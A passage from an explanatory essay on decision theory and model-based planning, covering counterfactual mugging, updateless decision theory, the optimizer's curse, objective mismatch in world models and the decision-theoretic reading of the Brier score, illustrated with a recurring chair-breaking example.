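Siniscalchi defends agents that keep Ellsberg's preferences and accept the change of plan. Such an agent can foresee that it will want to switch and take this into account. It won't pay $10 for the "black or yellow" ticket if it knows that it will later pay to exchange black for red. It would pay up to $33.33 for the chance to bet on "black or yellow" before hearing anything about the ball. Siniscalchi describes this apparent payment to avoid information as a trade-off between the value of information and the value of commitment. He adds that no basic rule of rationality requires everyone to find this behaviour embarrassing.

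Another response is to restrict the ranges of probabilities that an agent may have. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that an agent can have both properties if its range is "rectangular", meaning that combining the chance of the evidence from one distribution in the range with the updated probabilities from another always gives a distribution also in the range. The range for the urn isn't rectangular. If there are no yellow balls, the chance of "not yellow" is 1. If there are no black balls, the chance of red given "not yellow" is also 1. Combining the two makes red certain, although the agent knows that only 30 of the 90 balls are red. If the agent ignored this knowledge and added the distribution to its range, along with the others needed to make the range rectangular, it would prefer "red or yellow" from the start and never change its mind.

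Hill (2013) argues in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* that the conflict disappears if dynamic consistency applies only to the possibilities the agent foresees and plans for, rather than those a theorist selects. This helps if the agent never considered hearing "not yellow", but it helps less in this version of the urn, where the agent knows what it may hear and plans for it.

### A coin that has already landed

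The other assumption, that plans matter only through the acts they lead to, fails when somebody predicts the agent's plan and responds to it. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) describes a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, Omega, which tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Omega would have given you $10,000 if the coin had come up heads, but only if Omega predicted that you would pay after tails. You will never see Omega again.

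Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth

0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950

and a plan to refuse is worth nothing. After you learn that the coin came up tails, paying costs $100 and brings no benefit. Nesov notes that somebody who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to lose $1,000 if they refused. But you first hear of it when the coin has already landed.

Omega's prediction doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right with probability *q*, planning to pay is better by 5,000 × (2*q* − 1) − 50, which is positive when *q* is above 0.505.

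Unlike the agent in Ellsberg's example, you have a single probability for each state, so Brown's proof fails for a different reason. The proof constructs the best plan by separately choosing the best act after each possible piece of evidence, but the $10,000 you might receive after heads depends on what you would do after tails.

Causal decision theory advises you to refuse, because paying can't affect what would have happened after heads. According to LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging*, evidential decision theory, the family that includes Jeffrey's theory, gives the same answer. Unlike taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, paying can't be good news about money you might still receive, because you already know that the coin came up tails.

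### Choosing the plan instead of the act

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong, advises you to pay. The agent chooses the plan π that has the highest value of

Σₛ P(s) · U(π, s)

Here P is the agent's prior, and U(π, s) is what the whole plan leads to in state *s*, including anything that happens because somebody predicted the plan. The agent then takes the action the plan assigns to its observation, but doesn't use the observation to change the probabilities in the formula.

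In ordinary cases, an updateless agent acts as an updating agent would. With a prior of 0.1 for a crack in the chair, the best plan is still to stand after a creak and sit after silence. The updateless agent can also be certain that Omega's coin came up tails, and after seeing tails it would refuse a bet on heads at any odds. Bayes' rule still correctly describes what the agent should expect, but the updated probabilities no longer determine what it should do.

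Updateless choice therefore gives updating no separate role, but someone still has to supply the model's hypotheses and prior. This is awkward in Nesov's example because you had never thought of the game before Omega appeared. To decide to pay, you have to ask which plan you would have chosen if you had known about Omega's offer but not how the coin landed, and you need a reason to keep one piece of knowledge and leave out the other.

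A commenter on Nesov's post raised a similar difficulty by inventing No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose you will meet either Omega or No-mega, with probability *p* of meeting No-mega. Planning to pay Omega is worth 4,950 × (1 − p), and planning to refuse is worth 10,000 × p, so you should plan to pay only if *p* is below about 0.33. Meeting Omega rules out No-mega, but an updateless agent can't change *p* in response, so its choice still depends on how likely it thought No-mega was at the start.

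Infra-Bayesianism also recommends paying, but it keeps a form of updating. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives the agent one hypothesis for each plan that Omega might have predicted. If the agent does something Omega didn't predict, that branch is a contradiction and adds nothing to the expected loss. The expected losses below use a scale where winning $10,000 is a loss of 0, getting nothing is 0.99 and paying $100 is 1.

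| Agent's plan | Omega predicted payment | Omega predicted refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Because the agent guards against the worst case, it can't gain by assuming that Omega wrongly predicted payment. If the agent plays the game repeatedly and considers this set of hypotheses, it can have low regret only if it learns to pay.

The method can fail when a wrong prediction prevents the agent from ever disproving it. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. One holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 after seeing the million. If it predicts that the agent would take both, the second box is empty, and the agent can't show what it would have done with a full one. The agent can't rule out this prediction even if it plans to leave the $1,000,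 so that plan doesn't improve its worst case. If the predictor sometimes fills the box anyway, an agent that plays enough rounds does learn to leave the $1,000.

### Should anyone pay?

A defender of causal decision theory can accept the change of plan here too. On this view, you should commit to paying if you get the chance to do so before the toss, but refuse if you first hear about the game after tails. Omega is then rewarding a disposition that leads to a bad choice in your current situation. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* replied that if you want to be the sort of person who pays, you had better pay when the time comes. But wishing you had been such a person is not by itself a reason to hand over $100.

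A symmetrical version of the game makes refusing harder to defend. Omega asks for $100 whichever side the coin lands on, and then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would also have paid had the coin landed on the other side. People who pay end up with $9,900 either way, and people who refuse end up with nothing. In the original game, a refuser who sees tails is $100 better off than somebody who pays.

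According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that most people would agree to pay if Omega regularly made such offers. But then refusing today might lose them money tomorrow, so a causal decision theorist would also have a reason to pay. Another commenter suggested a more ordinary case. While you are out, a friend spends $100 on a lottery ticket for you. Only two tickets were left, and one of them is certain to win $10,000. Your friend picks the wrong one and asks for the $100 back. Many people would pay, but perhaps out of gratitude, or so that the friend will do it again.

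Others reject the example altogether. Omega only needs to be right slightly more than half the time, so the fact that nobody can predict people perfectly isn't enough to dismiss it. A better objection is that a real stranger who told this story would almost certainly be lying. That is a good reason to keep the $100, but an agent with strong evidence that the offer was genuine would still have to decide what to do.

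## How errors in the model become errors in action

Someone might keep the $100 because they estimate that strangers with such stories usually lie, and that estimate could be wrong. The harm a wrong estimate does depends on the decision. Someone who gives a chair a 0.05 chance of breaking expects sitting to be worth 4.5 and standing to be worth 0, so they sit. If the true chance is 0.08, sitting is worth only 1.2, but it is still better than standing, so the error does no harm. If the true chance is 0.2, sitting is worth −12, and they would have done better to stand.

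### Crossing the threshold

For this decision, an error matters only if the believed chance and the true chance *p* lie on opposite sides of 1/11. The loss is then

110 × |p − 1/11|

The believed chance does not appear in the formula. If the true chance is 0.2, a sitter who believes it is 0.05 and one who believes it is 0.0001 both lose 12. An error that barely crosses the threshold does little harm. A sitter who believes the chance is 0.090 when it is 0.092 loses only about 0.12.

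The person with the bad hip would stand at 0.05, 0.08 or 0.2, so neither of the first sitter's errors would cost them anything.

Someone who wrongly sits also tends to discover the mistake, because the chair eventually breaks. But someone who believes the chance of breaking is 0.2 when it is really 0.05 stands, loses 4.5, and learns nothing about the chair, so they can repeat the mistake indefinitely.

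### Errors over many steps

A small error in the model can affect many steps of a long plan. The standard result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration. It bounds the difference between a plan's true value and its value according to the model.

Suppose the agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a reward *t* steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where γ is the discount factor. No plan can then be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). Suppose also that the model's rewards are correct but its probabilities of moving from one state to the next are not. For each state, the model's error is the sum of the absolute differences between its probabilities and the true ones. Let ε be the largest of these errors.

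Write V(s) for the plan's true value from state *s*, and V̂(s) for its value according to the model. The difference between them has two parts:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ · Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] · V̂(s′) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s) · [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first part comes from the error at this step. The model has put at most ε/2 of the probability on the wrong states, since each misplaced bit counts twice in ε, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus. At worst, this moves probability between a state worth 1/(1 − γ) and a state worth nothing. The second part is the error in valuing the states that come next. If D is the largest difference for any state, then

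D ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)) + γD

and therefore

D ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

This bound grows with the square of the horizon, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. With a longer horizon, the model can make errors at more steps, and each error can affect more reward.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the lemma overstates the problem when the horizon is long. It allows the model to misplace a fresh ε/2 of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all of it. They tracked how much of the true and predicted probability still overlaps after each step, and derived the smallest bound that always holds. For ε = 0.01, the two bounds are:

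| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma | Smallest valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |

In their worst case, a machine earns 1 every minute and has a 0.005 chance each minute of breaking down for good. A model in which it never breaks down has an ε of only 0.01. At a discount factor of 0.99, the machine is worth 100 in that model but 66.9 in reality.

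An error in a plan's estimated value leads to a mistake in action only if it makes a worse plan rank above the best one. Suppose each estimate is off by at most D. The model could underrate the best plan by D and overrate another by D, so the agent can lose up to 2D by choosing the wrong plan. If the best plan is better than every alternative by more than 2D, the agent will choose it despite the errors.

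Actual losses are often much smaller than these bounds. The worst case occurs only when the errors all push the same way and confuse the best states with the worst. An error that raises or lowers every plan's value equally doesn't change which plan is chosen. Errors about states the plan never reaches also do no harm. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that replaces the largest error with an average over the states and actions the plan leads to in the model.

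But when an agent uses the model to choose a plan, its choice also determines which of the model's errors it encounters. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong.

### The option that looks best

An agent that chooses the option with the highest estimated value tends to choose one it has overestimated, even if its estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten options are all truly worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 1.54. It averages 0.85 with three options and about 3.24 with a thousand.

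*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate does not underrate its choice on average, provided each estimate is unbiased. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, while its true value is no higher. The agent therefore overrates its choice by at least as much as it overrates the best option, and its average error on the best option is zero.

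The effect shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54 on average. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects the original paper's figure of 0.22. Errors that all the options share matter less. Someone who misjudges their own weight will misjudge ten similar chairs in much the same way, so the error has little effect on how the chairs compare.

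An agent choosing among ten equally good options will be disappointed, but it has not chosen badly. The choice itself can go wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal explains that a more uncertain option can then rank above a better one. Suppose a carpenter tests ten kinds of chair five times each, and every kind really breaks 20% of the time. There is a 98% chance that at least one kind survives all five tests. If the carpenter reports that this kind never breaks, the sitter will value sitting on it at 10. Standing is known to be worth exactly 0, so the sitter will choose the chair, even though standing is better by 12.

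*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. Several countries have used statistical models to place refugees in cities where they are likely to find work. Researchers also used a model to estimate the benefit, and published employment gains of 22% to 75%. The paper simulates a similar problem in which no placement policy could beat random assignment. The usual methods still produced estimated gains of around 60%.

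They also searched a decade of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that reported gains from such policies. All but two used a model to evaluate the policy. A common safeguard is to train one model for choosing the policy and another, on separate data, for evaluating it. This removes the effect of random errors, but two models built in the same way can share a systematic error, which the evaluation will then miss. The false gains in the simulation do not prove that the reported gains were false. After seeing the criticism, one of the refugee teams developed estimates that don't rely on a model's predictions, and these supported a real improvement.

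### Planners and the model's mistakes

A planner that searches thousands of action sequences has far more options than a person choosing among ten chairs. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested what happens as the search continues. One common planner samples 300 sequences, keeps the 30 that the world model predicts will end closest to the goal, and samples again around those. It normally runs thirty of these rounds.

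Tian and colleagues tested a planner on 148 problems in which an agent had to get through a door between two rooms. They executed the planner's current best plan after every round. The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the model kept predicting that the plans were improving.

This decline occurred because the search moved towards plans that the model was especially wrong about. On average, 85% of a predicted difference between two candidate plans was real after 10 rounds, but only 44% was after 20. The simple version of the optimizer's curse doesn't explain the decline, because if every estimate is equally noisy, considering more options makes the agent overestimate its chosen option by more but doesn't make that option worse.

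Tian and colleagues traced the errors to the training data, where the recorded positions moved half as far as the images showed. The model therefore underestimated how far each action would move the agent, and the planner chose actions that were too large. The predicted distance to the goal barely helped identify which plans had gone wrong, because the planner had already made that distance small for all of them.

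In seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them, so a long search does not always do harm.

The search method can also matter. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) studied planners that repeatedly adjust a plan in whatever direction the model predicts will improve it fastest. In a maze task, the predicted distance to the goal fell while the true distance did not. The sampling planner showed almost no such gap, and Agrawal and colleagues suggested that it is more robust to model error. Tian and colleagues also found no lost problems with the sampling planner on a maze task, but their results with the two rooms show that this robustness doesn't carry over to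 every task.

### Replanning and short horizons

An agent can limit the damage by carrying out only the first part of its plan, observing the result, and planning again, so that errors have less time to build up. *HaM-World* (2026) notes that such a planner never needs an accurate prediction twenty steps ahead, because it starts from a real observation at every step. The ferry pilot's slightly wrong idea of the rudder does almost no harm for the same reason.

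Replanning helps only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. An agent on the wrong side of a wall can turn round, but the sitter can't replan halfway through a fall. The agent also chooses each new plan with the same faulty model. When Tian and colleagues tested a planner on a task with a robot arm and a cube, it succeeded 64% of the time with a single plan and 70% with replanning.

The agent can also plan less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, generated random environments with ten states and two actions, and estimated a model of each from limited data. The true discount factor was 0.99, but plans made with a much lower factor usually did better. The best planning horizon grew with the amount of data.

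One reason is that a short horizon reduces the number of plans that an error in the model could make look best. If the agent cares only about the next reward, and there are no ties, the same plan is best whatever the model predicts about later states. With a long enough horizon, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible plans in such an environment could each be best under some model.

A planner with a short horizon relies on what is good soon being a fair guide to what is good later. Suppose one plan earns 1 at each of the first seven steps and nothing afterwards, while another earns nothing for seven steps and then 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first plan looks better, at 5.2 against 4.8. If the true factor is 0.99, the first is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2, so an agent that chooses the first loses about 86 even with a perfect model. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026),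 in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured a similar loss on sixteen simulated robot-arm tasks. They replaced the learned model with the simulator, so that every prediction was correct, but let the planner look only five steps ahead. Success fell from 92% when the target was five steps away to 41% when it was twenty steps away.

The planner in that experiment picked whichever actions brought it closest to the target within five steps. Some tasks require a detour, such as moving the gripper into position before grasping, and others offer many actions that look equally good over five steps. With a learned model and distant goals, replanning raised success only from 23% to 30%. Predicting as far as the goal raised it to 47%. Nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration, which in effect supplied the long-range planning, raised it to 76%.

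### Shrinking the estimates

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as evidence. The agent starts with a prior for the true values, updates it by Bayes' rule, and ranks the options by their updated averages. This lowers high estimates, and lowers the noisiest ones most. If the prior is right, the agent will not be disappointed on average, because the updated averages account for the luck that made an option look good.

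Suppose the carpenter begins by treating every chance of breaking from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For the chair that survived five tests, Bayes' rule then gives a 1/7 chance of breaking, or about 0.14, instead of 0. That is above the sitter's threshold, so the sitter stands. The carpenter can make this correction without knowing anything about the sitter, so the optimizer's curse doesn't prevent separating the two jobs as long as the carpenter reports properly updated probabilities.

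The carpenter's estimate depends on the prior, and Ben-Haim asks where the agent is supposed to get it. A carpenter who expects one chair in twenty to break, and gives that expectation as much weight as twenty tests, will report a 0.04 chance of breaking after the same five tests, and the sitter will then sit and lose 12.

Machine learning methods often shrink estimates automatically to stop a model from fitting noise. Bastani and colleagues prove that this can produce false gains. Where data are scarce, the method pulls predictions towards a neutral value, so a terrible option may look average. A policy that favours such options will then seem better than it is, and its designer may not notice because the model remains accurate on most of the data.

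### Penalties for uncertainty

Another approach is to lower a plan's value wherever the model is likely to be wrong. Engineers can train several models and penalise plans on which the models disagree. In the two-room task, this raised the success rate from 39% to 61%. The penalty misses any mistake the models share, and here they may all have learned from the same faulty positions.

Tian and colleagues did better with a different penalty. They trained a small network to infer the agent's total movement between two successive predicted states, and the planner penalized plans that called for a different movement. Success rose to 76% without any change to the world model. The method assumes that the actions between two predictions add up. With a jointed arm, where they don't, success rose only from 37% to 41%. The method brought no significant gain for the planners that had rarely lost a solved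 problem, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%.

Eysenbach and colleagues penalise predicted events that would be unlikely in the real environment, and train a second network to recognise them. They prove that a plan's penalised score never exceeds its true value (on a logarithmic scale), which guards against choosing a plan because the model overrates it. The guarantee holds only if the second network is perfect.

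Penalizing an agent when its predictors disagree, for example about an unfamiliar chair, makes it cautious but discourages it from going where it would learn most. Rewarding the same disagreement makes the agent curious. An engineer might therefore want to reward disagreement while the agent can collect data safely, then penalize it once mistakes have serious consequences.

The remaining option is to repair the model. Correcting the recorded positions and training the model further raised success in the two rooms to 82% with no penalty, but somebody had to find the fault first. Agrawal and colleagues tried to find faults automatically by running the planner's own plans in a simulator and training the model on what really happened. With this method, the agent's goals affect what evidence is collected, because they determine which plans the planner tries, but the model still learns only to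 predict. The method did not improve planning in their experiments. They had more success training the model on states and actions that were changed slightly to make its predictions as bad as possible. The fast planner then matched or beat the sampling planner in a tenth of the time.

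## Whether the most accurate model is the best one for choosing

A more accurate model does not always lead to better choices. It did in the two-room task, where correcting the faulty positions improved the agent's plans. But for the chair with a 0.08 chance of breaking, the ordinary sitter did better with one carpenter's estimate of 0.005 than with the other's much closer estimate of 0.10. Separation of standards would hold if greater accuracy always improved choices, because an engineer could then compare world models by how well they predict, without asking what anybody wants to do with them.

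### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the machine learning version of this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers usually train a world model to give a high probability to whatever happened next in the data, without taking reward into account, and a planner then uses the model to collect reward.

The practice of fitting the model first comes from system identification, the branch of engineering that builds models of machines from measurements. Its methods assume practically unlimited data from every condition the machine could be in, which would give a model good enough for any task. A learning agent collects far less data, mostly along its own routes towards the goal, so its model is likely to be poor elsewhere.

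Lambert and colleagues showed that changing a model can greatly reduce the reward from planning with it without making its predictions less accurate. Their task was to keep a pole upright on a simulated cart. Planning with the original model earned a reward of 176, compared with more than 179 for expert runs. They then searched for changes to the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward, with a large penalty for any change that made held-out data less likely. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood slightly improved. The planned movements looked much the same as before except at one moment, when a small error caused the drop in reward.

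They had searched for a bad model, so this shows only that a model that predicts well can still lead to poor plans. But they also compared 1,000 models of the cart trained in the ordinary way. Models that assigned a higher likelihood to expert runs tended to earn more reward. Likelihood on data from the full range of states had no clear relation to reward.

### Errors in the wrong place

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested whether the location of a model's errors explains results like these. Their agent moves around a grid of 64 squares and has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. The six that matter for the task give the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe a coloured light, a light that switches at every step, and two moving objects,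 none of which affects the task.

Wang and colleagues gave the planner the true rules of this world plus random noise, and varied which numbers the noise affected. With noise only on the irrelevant numbers, the model had a total prediction error of 0.151 and the agent succeeded 97% of the time, as often as with no noise. With noise mainly on the relevant numbers, the total error was nearly the same, 0.152, but the agent succeeded 37% of the time.

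Across 55 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was −0.25, where −1 would mean that success always falls as error rises. The correlation was −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers alone. The design explains part of this difference, since the planner read only the six relevant numbers and errors in the others could not affect its choices. Total error can still mislead, because an engineer who saw only the total errors of 0.151 and 0.152 would have considered the models equally good.

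Which errors matter also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues compared a model with noise on the coloured light, which had a total error of 0.310, and a model with noise on the switching light, which had a total error of 0.333. Both succeeded 97% of the time on the original task. They then tested the same models on a new task, in which the coloured light showed which of two squares was the goal and which was a trap. The model with noise on the coloured light succeeded only 82% of the time, while the less accurate model still succeeded 97% of the time.

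### When better prediction stops helping

Cheung and He (2026) found a similar gap in models that learn from camera images. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, they continued training a published model on a task in which an agent pushes a block to a target. The first extra pass through the data reduced the prediction error by 32% and raised the success rate from 90.0% to 94.4%. Four more passes reduced the remaining error by 11%, but the success rate ended at 94.7%. Across the fifteen models saved after the first pass, the correlation between prediction error and success rate was −0.01.

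To check whether the agent had run out of failures to correct, Cheung and He looked separately at blocks that started where training data were sparse. Success there rose from 80.0% to 89.2% after the first pass and ended at 87.5%, so the agent still had failures that the better predictions did not correct.

However, the flat result is weaker evidence than it looks. If planning had kept improving at the same rate per unit of error removed as in the first pass, the later passes would have added only about one percentage point, and Cheung and He estimate that their tests cannot detect differences smaller than 4 to 7 points. Their result on a two-room task is more striking. Further training reduced the error there by 93%, but the success rate changed by −0.7 points, with an uncertainty range from −4.2 to +3.1.

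Success rates are also hard to compare because each model leads the planner to consider different plans. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, avoided this by fixing 128 candidate plans for each starting state and running all of them in a simulator. Every model then chose from the same plans, whose results were already known. On the states used for this first comparison, further training reduced prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method, but significantly improved the choice of plan in only seven.

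The error fell by 23% in two of these combinations. This closed half the gap between the original model's choices and those made with the true outcomes when the task was pushing a block, but the choices were no better on average when a robot arm had to move a cube. Training changed 80% of the chosen plans in the robot arm task, but only 13% got better and 16% got worse.

Training there had removed errors that don't change which plan looks best, such as errors shared by all the plans. Suppose three chairs have chances of breaking of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. One carpenter estimates 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16, and another estimates 0.05, 0.03 and 0.06. The second carpenter's average squared error is 30 times smaller. But someone who has to sit on one of the chairs will pick the safest one using the first carpenter's estimates and a riskier one using the second's. If they may also stand, the first carpenter's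 estimates will lead them to do so, since all three are above 1/11, and they will miss a good chair.

Lu and colleagues measured the error that remained after they shifted and rescaled all the scores together to reduce it as much as possible, since neither adjustment can change which plan scores best. On a separate set of test states, reductions in this remaining error had a rank correlation of 0.82 with improvements in the choice of plan. Reducing ordinary prediction error also tended to help, but it was a less reliable guide, with a correlation of 0.61.

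### Keeping only what affects value

If some errors don't matter, a model might as well make those and save its capacity for the rest. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Many planning methods repeat a single calculation. They start with a function *v* that gives a value to each state, and use the model to work out the value of following a plan for one more step:

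(T v)(s) = r(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s) · v(s′)

Here r(s) is the expected reward from following the plan in state *s*, P(s′ | s) is the model's probability that the plan leads from *s* to *s′*, and γ is the discount factor. Two models are value equivalent for a set of plans and a set of value functions if this calculation gives the same result with either model for every plan and value function in those sets. A planner that uses only those plans and value functions will then behave the same with either model.

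Suppose sitting in a sound chair is worth 10, and a particular chair has a 0.04 chance of a broken leg and a 0.01 chance of a split seat. An ordinary sitter values either fault at −100, so sitting in this chair is worth 4.5. A model with the two chances swapped also gives 4.5, so it is value equivalent for this sitter. Now suppose someone else would have to pay for the repair, and a leg costs more to fix than a seat, so they value a broken leg at −150 and a split seat at −110. Sitting is worth 2.4 to that person, but the swapped model gives 3.6. Only a model with the true probabilities gives the right value for both people.

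Grimm and colleagues prove that as the set of plans and value functions grows, the set of value-equivalent models shrinks until only the perfect model is left. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, 19 sufficiently different value functions are enough to determine all 1,900 probabilities, provided the plans cover every action. This fits with the theorems showing that competence at enough goals requires a world model.

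With few aims and a limited model, however, fitting the data can be a mistake. Suppose a chair wobbles harmlessly 45% of the time, breaks 5% of the time and otherwise stays still. The carpenter's form has room for only one number, which the reader will use as both the chance of a wobble and the chance of a break. The number that makes the observations most likely is 0.25, which would make sitting worth −17.5, so the sitter would stand. Writing 0.05 would fit the observations much worse, because it understates the wobbling, but it would give sitting its correct value of 4.5. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model in this way even when one is available.

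They also trained deliberately small models on simple tasks, such as moving between four rooms and balancing a pole. Models trained for value equivalence led to better plans than models trained for likelihood, especially among the smallest models. The researchers suggest the same principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model.

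### Training a model for its decision

An engineer can go further and adjust the model according to how well the resulting choices turn out, which is called decision-focused training. The model makes a prediction, a planner chooses the action that looks best given that prediction, and the engineer measures the loss from that action. The training method then works backwards through the planner to find which changes to the model would have reduced the loss. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviews 46 papers that try to align a model with its use, by this and three other kinds of method. It gives self-driving cars as an example of where such alignment could help. Engineers often develop the traffic-forecasting program separately from the steering program, and each can pass its own tests even though the two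 fail when used together.

In the chair example, the ordinary sitter does equally well with any probability below 1/11, so training on this sitter's results gives no reason to prefer the true value, 0.05, to 0.0001. But if the person with the bad hip then relies on 0.0001, they will sit, for an expected value of −40.5. They would have stayed standing if they had used 0.05.

Using the sitter's results to adjust the number is also difficult in practice. A small change to the number usually doesn't affect what the sitter does, so the results give little indication of which way to adjust it. Lambert and colleagues reported in 2020 that methods of this kind had been difficult to scale to complex systems.

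### The case for accuracy

An agent often doesn't know what it will later need its model for. In the grid world, a model that left out the coloured light would have worked just as well on the original task, but it would have been useless for telling the goal from the trap later. Wang and colleagues also mention an analysis of MuZero that found its model accurate on the games it was trained on but poor at evaluating unfamiliar ways of playing.

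It can also be hard to tell which errors matter, even for one known aim. Wang and colleagues trained small neural networks on 20,000 recorded steps from the original task, giving different weights to different errors. The table shows each network's total error, its error on the six relevant numbers, and how often the agent succeeded.

| Training | Total error | Relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
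| Equal weight on all numbers | 0.145 | 0.076 | 75% |
| Extra weight on picking up the key and opening the door | 0.128 | 0.043 | 79% |
| Extra weight on the relevant numbers | 0.111 | 0.020 | 35% |
| Relevant numbers only | 0.102 | 0.011 | 4% |

The network with the lowest error on both measures was almost useless. Its predictions several steps ahead drifted away from anything in its training data. Weighting the key and the door may have helped, but the difference from equal weighting is within the margin of error. So knowing exactly which numbers mattered was not enough to train a better model, and Wang and colleagues' attempt to estimate relevance from data failed too.

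Another network learned from 12,000 steps of purely random movement, in which the agent hardly ever picked up the key. The network never learned that the agent would be carrying the key after picking it up, so the planner could not find a way through the door and the agent never succeeded. The network's average error was small on every number it predicted, because the event it got wrong was so rare. This counts against average accuracy as a measure, but the natural remedy was to predict more accurately what happens when the agent picks up the key.

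Wei and colleagues add a theoretical point in favour of accuracy. For an ideal Bayesian, learning how each action changes the state is enough both to update the model and to choose the best plan. As with the posterior in control theory, problems arise when representing the agent's uncertainty in full takes too much computation.

### Accuracy as average usefulness

The Brier score is the squared error of a forecast, (y − q)², where *q* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody's aims appear in the formula, but one can derive it from them.

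Suppose many people read a carpenter's forecast *q*, the probability that a chair will break. Each person stands if *q* is above their threshold *c* and sits if it is below. The loss is *c* for standing when the chair would have held, and 1 − *c* for sitting when it breaks. This makes *c* the right threshold, because sitting and standing have equal expected losses when the probability of breaking is *c*. For the ordinary sitter, the loss is 10 for standing needlessly and 100 for falling. Dividing both by their sum, 110, gives 1/11 and 10/11, so *c* is 1/11.

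Now let the thresholds be spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the chair breaks, the people who sat are those with thresholds above *q*, and the average loss over everybody is

∫ (1 − c) dc, from q to 1, = (1 − q)² / 2

If the chair holds, the people who stood needlessly are those with thresholds below *q*, and the average loss is

∫ c dc, from 0 to q, = q² / 2

In both cases, the average loss is (y − q)²/2, or half the Brier score. For example, if the forecast is 0.10 and the chair holds, a tenth of the people stood needlessly and lost 0.05 each on average, so the average loss over everybody is 0.005.

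*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces this way of analysing scores to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966, which Mark Schervish later generalised. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, set out a method of comparing forecasters that includes both the standard accuracy scores and all simple choices between two options. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use the result to argue that researchers should judge forecasts by the decisions they support. (They drop the factor of two when stating the theorem, but it appears in their proof.)

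The derivation applies to the two carpenters' estimates. The true chance was 0.08. An estimate of 0.10 misleads only people with thresholds between 0.08 and 0.10, who are 2% of everyone, while an estimate of 0.005 misleads those with thresholds between 0.005 and 0.08, who are 7.5%. For an estimate q, the extra average loss is (0.08 − q)²/2, which is 0.0002 for the first estimate and about 0.0028 for the second. The ordinary sitter, whose threshold is about 0.091, is among the 2%, and the person with the bad hip is among the 7.5%. So a carpenter who doesn't know who will read the slip has a practical reason to prefer 0.10.

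### Whose decisions count?

Spreading the thresholds evenly makes an assumption about people's aims. It assumes that a threshold of 0.01 is as common as one of 0.5, and that the total stakes of the decision are the same for everybody, though a fall is ten times worse for the person with the bad hip than for the ordinary sitter.

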